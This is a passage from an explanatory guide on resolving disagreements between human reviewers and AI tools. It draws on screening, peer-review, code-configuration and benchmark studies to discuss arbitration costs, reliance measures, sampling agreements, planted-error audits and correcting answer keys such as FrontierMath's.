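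Arbiters also make mistakes when no AI is involved. In the all-human workflow, the pairs rejected 26 of the 352 cancers that the same centres had originally found.

#### Why correct findings lost

Many of the reversals happened because the AI located the cancer poorly. It draws boxes around suspicious areas, and for 84 of the 93 cancers, Warren and colleagues could compare those boxes with where the cancer was or later appeared.

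| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, the AI was right to recall the woman but marked the wrong place on the image. If the arbiters looked closely at the box and found nothing there, rejecting it was sensible. A rule that matches findings by location would not count these as correct findings.

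False boxes may have distracted the arbiters or made the AI seem unreliable. The overruled cancers averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all the cancers.

The arbiters could also see the woman's previous mammograms, which the AI could not. These were available for 75% of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with about half of the cases that went to arbitration in the AI workflow. An area that has not changed in three years looks harmless, so the arbiters may have discounted the AI's mark for a reason that is generally sound but was wrong in these cases. Readers said that the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases that had them, but also in 60% of all cases that had them, so the images can be only part of the explanation.

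The AI's boxes came with neither a confidence score nor the suspected type of abnormality, so an arbiter who could see nothing unusual had little else to go on. Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cases and 48% of all its arbitrated cases.

Distrust of the AI could also have contributed. The arbiters knew which opinion came from the AI, and only one of the 22 had worked with such a tool before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five answers. They looked at the mammograms before seeing either opinion but did not have to record a judgement then, so the study cannot show whether they had missed the cancer or had suspected it and then changed their minds.

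Better arbitration would not have found all 93 cancers earlier. Some of those diagnosed later may have been too small to diagnose at the time, even if the woman had been recalled for tests. But in 24 cases the AI marked only the right place, and two trained people still decided against recall.

When a finding is hard for people to see, asking another person with the same training to look at the same image is a weak check. Warren and colleagues suggest sending the AI's most confident cases straight to recall or offering some women additional imaging. In software, the arbiter could similarly run the code under the disputed conditions rather than read it a third time.

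### Adding the AI as a third reader

A screening centre can also keep both radiologists and add the AI, sending its findings to the same consensus conference as theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested this at six sites in Germany with 15,356 women. The radiologists did their own readings without seeing the AI's results, which were available at the conference. The study also estimated what the results would have been with the AI and only one radiologist.

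| German third-reader study | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI (estimate) | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 105 | about 110 | 115 |
| Cases sent to the conference | 1,403 | 1,848 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 704 | 838 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists found ten more cancers but led to 861 more conference cases and 149 more recalls. That is about 86 conference cases and 14 false recalls for each extra cancer. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found about half as many extra cancers with only 15 more recalls, though the difference from two radiologists in cancers found was too small to be statistically reliable.

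The kinds of cancer matter as well as the number found. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a low-risk type. The 13 cancers the AI missed included four of the study's 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. That is a good reason to keep human readers even when the AI finds more cancers than the average radiologist, as it did here (102 compared with 88).

The study had no long follow-up, so nobody knows how many correct AI findings the conference dismissed. The London study could count such cases only because its follow-up was long enough for later cancers to appear. A team that judges its arbiters by the faults they confirm won't find out which real faults they rejected.

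The whole conference does not need to meet for every finding that only the AI raises. Lehnen and colleagues describe earlier work by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist reviewed those cases, and cancer detection still rose by 7%.

### When an arbiter is worth the cost

A team should escalate a disagreement when doing so avoids an expected loss greater than the value of the arbiter's time. As before, *p* is the chance that the finding is right, and *c* is the loss from a miss as a multiple of the loss from a false alarm. Without an arbiter, the team would either act on the finding, with an expected loss of 1 − *p*, or dismiss it, with an expected loss of *pc*, whichever loss is smaller.

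An arbiter with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t* also makes both kinds of mistake, with an expected cost of *p*(1 − *s*)*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*). If the arbiter's time costs *k*, escalation pays when:

min(*pc*, 1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *s*)*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)] > *k*

Suppose the arbiter in the invented example has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, like the reviewer, and makes errors independently of the reviewer and the tool. For a tool-only finding, *p* is 8.6%. With *c* at 20, the expected loss is 1.72 from dismissing the finding and 0.91 from acting on it, so the team would act. Calling the arbiter lowers the expected loss to 0.39, a reduction of 0.52. For a reviewer-only finding, the reduction is 0.34.

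These limits are easier to apply when given in minutes. If blocking a sound item wastes an hour of someone's work, the arbiter can spend up to 31 minutes on a finding that only the tool reported and up to 20 minutes on one that only the reviewer reported. An arbiter who needs half an hour per finding should take only those that the tool alone reported.

If the arbiter settles all 2,950 disagreements, the workflow flags 912 of the 1,000 faulty items and 228 of the 19,000 sound ones, giving a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 98.8%. The weighted total of mistakes is 1,988, compared with 3,355 when either side can block an item, but the 1,988 doesn't include the arbiter's time.

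#### Sorting before escalating

The limit of 0.52 assumes that the team cannot tell one tool-only finding from another. The answer changes if the team separates findings that have a failing test from the rest.

| Finding | Chance that it is right | Best choice without an arbiter | Most that an arbiter is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-only, no failing test | 1.9% | Dismiss | 0.25 |
| Reviewer-only | 12.3% | Act | 0.34 |
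| Tool-only, with a failing test | 79% | Act | Nothing |

An arbiter who ignored the tests would spare the team about 34 false alarms among the 172 tested findings but miss 27 real faults. If a missed fault counts as much as 20 false alarms, the team should act on those findings without calling the arbiter. An arbiter helps most when *p* is close to 4.8%, the threshold for acting on a finding. With this arbiter, escalation cannot improve the outcome when *p* is above 19% or below 0.3%, even if the arbiter's time is left out of the calculation.

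Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Humans Step In?* that escalating the cases where the two sides are furthest apart works poorly. They had AI models score 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on each of ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They then tested which human judgements would most help to predict the reviewers' average overall score.

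Their rule favours an aspect if it matters to the overall score and if the AI's scores do not already predict what people will say about it. In its simplest form:

value of asking a person = (effect on the outcome)² × (variance in human judgement that the AI leaves unexplained)

Predictions using the AI model GPT-5-mini and human judgements on three aspects chosen this way were off by an average of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. Using human judgements on all ten aspects gave nearly the same error, 0.481. When Tan and colleagues asked about only two aspects, picking those with the largest expected gap between AI and human judgements gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than their own rule did.

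The predictability of a gap can matter more than its size. If a tool always rates severity one level too high, the team can subtract a level and needs no arbiter. A smaller gap may need one if nobody can tell in advance which way it will go.

The experiment used human judgements that a language model had extracted from old reviews, so it did not test whether live decisions improve. Any rule of this kind can also miss subjects that reviews rarely mention. This one never selected ethics for human judgement, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing some subjects in advance that always go to a person, and sending a random sample of cases for full human review. A software team might choose privacy and legal compliance as the subjects that always go to a person.

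#### An arbiter who distrusts the tool

The calculation so far overestimates the arbiter's accuracy, because disputed items are often harder than ordinary ones. The NHS arbiters cleared 74% of the AI's false recalls, not the 95% assumed here. At that specificity, the limit for a tool-only finding falls from 0.52 to 0.33.

Bias against the tool would do more damage. Suppose the arbiter accepts only 40% of the tool's correct findings but still accepts 80% of the reviewer's and rejects 95% of the wrong ones from either side. The workflow then catches the 680 faults that both sides flagged, 96 that only the reviewer flagged and 68 that only the tool flagged. Overall sensitivity drops from 91.2% to 84.4%, slightly below the tool's own 85%.

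The total cost of mistakes becomes 3,348, almost exactly what it was when either side could block an item and there was no arbiter. The 2,950 arbitrations would have gained the team almost nothing.

### Models as arbiters

An AI model can arbitrate thousands of disagreements quickly and cheaply, and it has no colleague to protect. But it may make the same mistakes as the tool, and even a more powerful model will lack facts that are missing from the record.

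In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct proof for comparison. Under the rule that a proof passes only if all three models pass it, the result differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Its grade matched the human's on 22 and the three models' combined result on 18.

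That is close to an even split, and 40 proofs are too few to show a preference for either side. GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument, and its verdict then depended on one technical question, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The people running the competition can answer that question by setting a standard, whereas another model can only guess which standard the human grader used.

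Different grading scales had also created disagreements. Human graders could give any mark from 0 to 7, while the instructions limited the models to 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a pass required at least 6. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. A model that rated such a proof as mostly right had to round its mark up to a pass or down to 1. Letting the models use the whole scale would probably remove some of these disputes with less work than sending them to an arbiter.

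A study of software configuration shows how easily a team can overrate an AI model used as an arbiter. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) checked 95 files that tell GitHub, a code-hosting service, how to build and test a program automatically. Four small AI models answered 30 questions about each file with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". In 988 of the 2,850 cases, each a single question about a single file, no more than two models agreed, and GPT-5 acted as arbiter.

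| Outcome of the 988 disputes | Answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 settled the dispute | 564 |
| People checked the answer | 79 |
| Nobody checked the answer, and the later analysis left it out | 345 |

Abrokwah and Ghaleb counted a dispute as settled when GPT-5 sided with an answer that two of the models had given. This measures agreement, not correctness. An arbiter choosing at random among the three possible answers would have settled two-thirds of the disputes if the models had split two against two, and a third if they had split two, one and one. GPT-5 settled 57%, which falls between those rates, so that figure alone is not evidence of good judgement.

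GPT-5 reportedly agreed with experts in 87% of the 79 hand-checked cases, and the method reportedly cut manual checking by 81%. But that reduction comes from hand-checking only a sample of 79 of the 424 unresolved answers, and GPT-5 did not resolve the other 345.

The paper that reports the 87% also reports that GPT-5 was right only 48% of the time on 295 answers that people had validated. Phi-4, one of the small models whose disputes GPT-5 was supposed to settle, scored 49%. The paper does not explain how these answers relate to the ones behind the 87%, so a team should not take 87% as the arbiter's accuracy.

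Many of the disputes concerned missing context. The models often called for checks on user input in files that accepted none, or for security scanning without information on whether the project needed it. GPT-5 received the same kind of file and had no access to the project's developers. A model arbiter is more promising when it can obtain new evidence, for example by running a test or finding the code that calls a disputed function. If it can't, it should be allowed to return the dispute unresolved.

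A team should also avoid using another copy of the tool as the arbiter. If the copy always sided with the original, the tool would in effect decide alone. In the invented example, that costs more than having no arbiter and letting either side block the item. The same is true of a human arbiter who always sides with the reviewer.

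## Measuring whether the workflow improves decisions

To find out whether a workflow is worth running, a team has to compare the workflow's final decisions with those the reviewer and the tool would each have made alone. The comparison should cover mistakes, working time and delay, because a workflow can do well on one and badly on another.

### Comparing the workflow with each judge alone

In the invented example, a missed fault is as bad as 20 false alarms, and a false alarm wastes an hour of work. A team can therefore count its mistakes in hours and add the arbiter's time, which here is half an hour per disagreement.

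| Invented example | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes | Arbiter's hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every item | 95.0% | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Reviewer alone | 94.3% | 4,950 | 0 | 4,950 |
| Tool alone | 89.8% | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 |
| Either can block | 86.1% | 3,355 | 0 | 3,355 |
| Arbiter settles every disagreement | 98.4% | 1,988 | 1,475 | 3,463 |
| Reviewer decides, except where the tool has a failing test | 94.8% | 2,266 | 0 | 2,266 |

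Accuracy is a misleading measure here too, because someone who cleared every item without looking would be right more often than the reviewer but would miss all 1,000 faults. Sending every disagreement to an arbiter gives the highest accuracy, but the arbiter's time makes it slightly more expensive than letting either side block an item.

These totals leave out the reviewer's time on the 20,000 items, which the team would save by letting the tool decide alone. If a review takes more than about eight minutes on average, the tool alone is cheaper than any workflow in the table. If a miss cost as much as 100 false alarms, a review would have to take more than half an hour for the tool alone to be cheaper. A team that wants to drop human review to save money should therefore first check its estimate of what a miss costs.

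Delay needs to be measured separately from working time, because a dispute that takes half an hour to arbitrate can wait three days in a queue. Two useful measures are the median time from submission to decision and the time for the slowest tenth of items, which probably includes most of the disputed ones.

The tool's results are easy to collect if the team logs each verdict before anyone replies to it. The reviewer's unaided results are harder to collect. A first judgement recorded before the reviewer sees the tool's output approximates them, but a reviewer who knows that a tool will also check the item may look less carefully. Switching the tool off for a random set of items gives a fairer baseline. That set has to be large, because 1,000 random items would contain only about 50 faults, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on 50 faults could easily be off by 11 percentage points.

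### What experiments have found

Many combinations of people and AI fail this comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

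The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. One group of researchers in the collection found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

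The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and a possible gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, though the true effect could be zero). Deciding whether an item is faulty is a choice among fixed options, so the loss is the relevant result for review work.

However, the analysis provides little evidence about arbitration or rules that let either side block an item, because in more than 95% of the systems a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which can miss a reduction in harm. In the invented example, letting either side block an item has the lowest accuracy in the table, but its mistakes do about a third less harm than those of the reviewer or the tool alone.

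Newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest did not include the AI working alone. A company that leaves this comparison out of its pilot will also be unable to tell whether the combination does better than the AI alone.

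In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection had divided the task in advance, which was too few to establish this. Combinations also improved more on the performance of people alone when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are correlations, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The researchers checked the AI agents' work themselves, on only 30 papers at each stage.

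A team can aim higher than beating the better of the two judges. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also compares results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. In the invented example, the lowest total achievable from the two verdicts alone is 3,355, which comes from letting either side block. A workflow with long discussions and a total of 4,000 would beat both the reviewer and the tool, but the team would do better using this simple rule without the discussions.

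### Good and bad changes of mind

If a workflow does badly, the team needs to know whether its reviewers reject good advice or accept bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a measure for each:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice

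Both measures require the reviewer to give a first judgement before seeing the advice. Without it, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who reached the right answer took it from the tool or already had it.

In the invented example, the reviewer's first judgement is wrong in 1,025 of the 2,950 disagreements and right in 1,925. The table shows how four reviewers would score if they made the same first judgements but responded differently to the tool. The override rate is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer rejects the tool's verdict.

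| How the reviewer responds | Override rate | Final agreement with the tool | Wrong first judgements corrected | Right first judgements kept | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 100% | 85% | 0% | 100% | 1,925 |
| Always adopts the tool's verdict | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1,025 |
| Overrides 65% at random | 65% | 90% | 35% | 65% | about 1,610 |
| Always chooses correctly | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 2,950 |

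The perfect reviewer settles about 1,340 more disagreements correctly than the random reviewer, but both have the same override rate and agree with the tool equally often. A manager who tracked only those two figures could not tell the reviewers apart.

Overall agreement can also be high even when two tests rarely agree on positive results, as the FDA warns in its guidance on evaluating diagnostic tests. In the invented example, the reviewer's and the tool's first judgements match on 85% of items, mostly because both clear so many sound ones. The tool flags only 44% of the items the reviewer flags, and the reviewer flags only 28% of the items the tool flags.

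Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. After judging each review, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. By design, the AI was wrong on half the reviews. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's answer.

| Hotel-review experiment | AI's answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
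|---|---|---|
| Wrong first judgements corrected | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right first judgements kept | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice (p = 0.05), and the small drop in how often they kept their correct judgements could be due to chance. But participants still rejected most of the corrections they needed, and their final accuracy was not significantly better than when they worked alone.

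Other experiments show why a team should report both measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their wrong judgements when explanations included examples than when explanations only pointed to features. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their right judgements than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall score alone would have suggested that explanations helped people spot bad advice.

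The measures also give all mistakes equal weight. In the invented example, the 1,025 wrong first judgements consist of 855 false alarms and 170 missed faults. A reviewer who withdrew all the false alarms but corrected none of the missed faults would still have corrected 83% of the wrong judgements. A review team should therefore calculate each measure separately for faulty and sound items.

There is no settled standard yet. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, finds little work on whether such measures remain valid across fields. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first judgement and the advice already agree. Those cases make up 85% of the items in the invented example, and the team has to check some of them too.

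### The bias from checking only disagreements

Disagreements are few and obviously contain mistakes, so evaluators may be inclined to check only those. Medical researchers did this when they evaluated DNA tests for infectious diseases, using a method known as discrepant analysis. They compared the new test with an older one, used a further test to settle the cases where the two differed, and assumed that the results were correct wherever the two tests agreed.

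In *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (2001) showed that the method can substantially overestimate a test's sensitivity and specificity. He also objected to it in principle, because the new test helps determine the answers that researchers then use to score it. When the new test and the old one make the same mistake, researchers count it as a correct result for both.

In the invented example, the reviewers and the tool both flag 775 items, 95 of which are sound. Suppose the team assumes that all 775 are faulty and settles the disagreements correctly, finding 170 faulty items that only the tool flagged and 120 that only the reviewers flagged. It then counts 775 + 170 + 120 = 1,065 items as faulty, including the 95 sound ones, and the tool appears to have caught 945 of the 1,065.

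| Invented example | True value | If the team assumes that agreements are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 1,000 | 1,065 |
| Tool's sensitivity | 85% | 88.7% |
| Reviewer's sensitivity | 80% | 84.0% |
| Tool's specificity | 90% | 90.5% |
| Reviewer's specificity | 95% | 95.5% |

Suppose the team instead examines every flagged item, including those that both sides flagged. It then finds the 95 shared false alarms but still misses the 30 faults in items that both sides cleared, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 850 out of 970, or 87.6%.

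The error is larger when the reviewer and the tool tend to miss the same faults, which is also the workflow's most serious weakness. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss 116 faults, and the team would know of only 884. The tool's sensitivity would then appear to be 96% and the reviewer's 90%, although neither had improved.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from disagreements alone, even with a perfect referee. Checking disagreements can show which side is right more often, but not by how much. The referee must also be better than either test, since repeating one of them provides no useful information about performance. This is another reason for an arbiter to run the disputed code instead of just rereading it.

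### Sampling the agreements

The remedy is to check a random sample of the items on which both sides agree. If *q* is the share of those items that are wrong, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*), or roughly 3/*q* when *q* is small

For items that both sides flag, *q* is about 12%, so 25 checks are enough. Double clears contain only 30 faults in 16,275 items, so the team would need about 1,600 checks, or 800 hours at half an hour each, to be fairly sure of finding at least one fault.

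A smaller sample can still rule out the worst case. With a correlation of 0.6, the double clears would contain 116 faults, and about 420 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If those checks found nothing, the team would have good evidence that its reviewer and tool do not both miss that many faults. The double clears could still contain some faults, since a sample of that size would miss all of them almost half the time if there were 30.

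The team can also concentrate its checks on riskier items, such as large changes, areas that the tool listed as not examined, or items that the tool scored just below its threshold. If a third of the double clears contained 24 of the 30 faults, about 680 checks within that third would be enough to find one. The team should still check some of the remaining items, because otherwise nobody would notice if its idea of "risky" were wrong. When the team estimates the total number of faults, it has to give more weight to each fault from the lightly sampled group. If it checks one item in 50 there and one in 10 in the risky group, each fault it finds counts as 50 in the lightly sampled group and 10 in the risky group.

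Some missed faults eventually show up by themselves, as the cancers in the London screening study did over the next 39 months. A team can trace each outage or customer complaint back to the review that missed the fault. This takes few resources, but the team has to wait for faults to appear and will miss those that do no visible harm.

### Planting errors

A team can learn about shared misses much faster by planting faults of its own, because it then knows in advance which double clears are wrong. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* to test AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning.

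Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones. An altered copy normally contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between two sections. Across the three altered copies, each type of error was subtle once, clear once and blatant once. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a result in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

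The table shows the share of planted errors that four of the twelve systems found in the astrophysics papers. Three are general AI models given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report. The fourth is Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
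| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

A total score can hide a serious gap, such as GPT-5.5's in citations. Skepthical did better on citations because its software always retrieves and reads the cited papers. Claude Code, an AI coding agent in the same test, could access papers online but never retrieved one. Skepthical's advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where the models probably knew the literature better.

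The choice of model made the most difference, but instructions also mattered a great deal. Claude Code found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence instruction and 61.0% with detailed instructions. It wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims when given the detailed instructions, and none when given the one-sentence instruction. A team should therefore test the exact configuration it uses and retest it whenever the model or prompt changes.

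#### Clean copies

A system could find every planted error by flagging every sentence, so the test also needs items without planted errors. Real papers contain mistakes of their own, so a flag on one of these items may be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues had AI models and software check each such flag.

For most systems, less than 10% of the flags were clearly false. This is a share of flags, so it doesn't directly measure specificity. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Only 2.8% were clearly false, but authors would still have to read every flag on their papers. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading models, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

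AI models also decided which planted errors each review had caught, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. A team with a few hundred planted errors can match them to findings by hand.

#### Testing the reviewer too

The benchmark tested only AI systems, but a team can give its reviewers and its tool the same altered and clean items, without showing either the other's answers. With 200 planted faults, the reviewer and tool in the invented example would both miss about six if their errors were independent, and about 23 if their misses had a correlation of 0.6. The team could detect that difference without searching through thousands of items that both had cleared.

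Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Zubeldia and colleagues used AI models to write theirs, and warn that the mix may not match the errors that occur naturally in papers. Putting back faults the team has already fixed can make the test more realistic, provided the tool can't look up the original fix. Even then, planted faults are better for comparing two workflows, or the same workflow at different times, than for estimating how many faults reach customers.

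In a live system, somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove each one before release. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults to test the workflow, but not where the faults are. If reviewers expect to be ranked by the faults they miss, they may protect themselves by flagging more items that have no faults, much as tennis officials changed their calls once players could challenge them. The team could detect that change only by tracking how often reviewers flag fault-free items.

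### Warning signs between tests

Sampling and planted-error tests are occasional, so a team also needs signs it can check every week. The signs below are inferred from the earlier evidence, and each can have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Very short review times | The items are small or routine | Compare how many planted faults quick and slow reviews catch |
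| Overrides without reasons | The tool produced a batch of obvious false alarms | Ask someone else to examine a random sample of them |
| One side nearly always wins | That side really is right more often | Compare its share of wins with its share of right answers in a checked sample |
| Fewer disagreements, with the same tool and kind of work | The team has clarified a rule that used to cause them | Have reviewers judge some items without the tool |

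Review times can be interpreted only in relation to the item being reviewed. The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal", which would be far too short for reviewing a 900-line code change.

The share of disagreements that each side wins also needs a benchmark, which is the share in which that side is right. In the invented example, the reviewer is right in 65% of all disagreements. If the reviewer won 95% of them, the tool would win only about 150, although it was right in 1,025, so the team would settle at least 880 wrongly. For tool-only findings, though, the reviewer should win 91% of the time, because 91% of those findings are wrong.

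## Using resolved disagreements to correct the tool, the rule or the answer key

Settling a disagreement fixes one item but not the cause, which may be a file the tool cannot open, a vague rule or a wrong answer key. That cause will keep producing disagreements until someone corrects it. To find such causes, a team needs to log how each dispute began and how it ended.

### The disagreement log

A log entry covers the whole dispute, unlike a finding record, which covers one side's claim. The entry below is for the dispute over the spreadsheet export that loses its last 100 rows. The reviewer withdrew the rejection after the tool's second run.

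| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Change to the orders export, version 9f3c2ab |
| Reviewer's first judgement | No fault, recorded before the reviewer saw the tool's finding |
| Tool's first judgement | The export drops the last 100 rows when the number of rows is a multiple of 100 (confidence 79%) |
| Evidence | `test_two_full_pages` fails, and a run from the calling code with 199 orders produces only 100 rows |
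| Decision | Fault confirmed; the reviewer cited the 199-order run |
| Cause | Slip: the reviewer overlooked that the summary row can bring the total to 200 |
| Later outcome | In three months, look for customer reports of missing orders |
| Correction and owner | The export's maintainer adds the 199-order case to the permanent tests |

Nobody should edit the two first judgements afterwards, or the log will show two judges who agreed from the start.

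The exact version reviewed matters for the reviewer's objections as well as the tool's findings. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns that a criticism can be mathematically sound but still wrong if the formula was corrupted before it reached the critic. It recommends recording a checksum of the manuscript (similar to Anthropic's hash), the reviewer's expertise, what they checked, which tools they used and what remains unresolved, so that someone else can check the review.

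The decision field needs more options than "right" and "wrong". *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with databases that software compiles from scientific papers, lets a reviewer accept a flagged value, repair it or hold it with a stated reason. If someone has to use the value before review, it gets less weight. Review teams most often lack the "hold" option. Without it, a finding that nobody could prove goes into the log as a false alarm.

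### Where each cause leads

| Pattern in the log | What to correct | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| The tool keeps misreading the same kind of code | The model, its prompt or the software around it | The tool's maintainer |
| The tool keeps lacking the same fact | Its access to that file or data | The tool's maintainer |
| One type of finding is nearly always wrong | The threshold for that type | Whoever answers for missed faults |
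| Several reviewers miss the same kind of fault | Training or a checklist | The head of the review team |
| Reviewers with the same facts disagree with each other | The wording of the rule | The rule's author |
| A reference answer fails when someone works it out again | The answer key, and every score that used it | The key's maintainer |

One proven mistake is enough reason to correct an answer key, but a change to a tool should wait for a pattern because it affects every later item. At the teaching hospital where half of all alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners, counting the alerts by type would have revealed the pattern.

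When a tool's finding is right, the correction may belong in the reviewed work or in its source. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes both cases. The project translated theorems from 50 published papers into a formal language that a proof-checking program can read. After people had reviewed the translations, two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audited them, and people checked the models' reports. The audit found nothing significant for 32 papers. For 11, it found mistakes in the translation, which the project fixed. For the other 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. If the log had recorded only "tool right" for all 18, readers could not have told which corrections belonged in the dataset and which concerned the original papers.

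Changing a threshold takes more evidence than a few memorable disputes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let an inexpensive AI judge called JEV settle the comparisons it was confident about and pass the rest to GPT-6 Astra. They chose the confidence threshold on one set of labelled items, froze it and tested it on others. With about 100 labelled items, picking the threshold by its estimated accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two percentage points. Picking it by the lower end of the estimate's margin of error cut that risk to about 5%. A team that retunes its tool on 100 settled disputes should take the same precaution.

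A threshold set for one kind of work may not suit another. In one test, JEV passed on 31% of items. In a later test on two new, harder kinds of work, each with its own threshold, it had to pass on 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy.

### FrontierMath: an answer key with errors in 42% of problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had expert mathematicians review each problem. A model gets no credit when its answer differs from the key, even if the key is wrong, unless someone reopens the case.

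Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were low. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the error rate in the original release at 7%. At the time, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious figure.

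In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a human review. It released the corrected benchmark on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these counts:

| FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
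|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch's announcements do not name the people who checked the flags or give the number of flags they rejected. Without that number, nobody outside Epoch can calculate how accurate the AI was. The fatal flags announced in May covered about 117 problems (a third of 350), so at least 30 of the 147 affected problems were not among them. The AI-assisted review was still under way in May, and the final count may include lesser errors.

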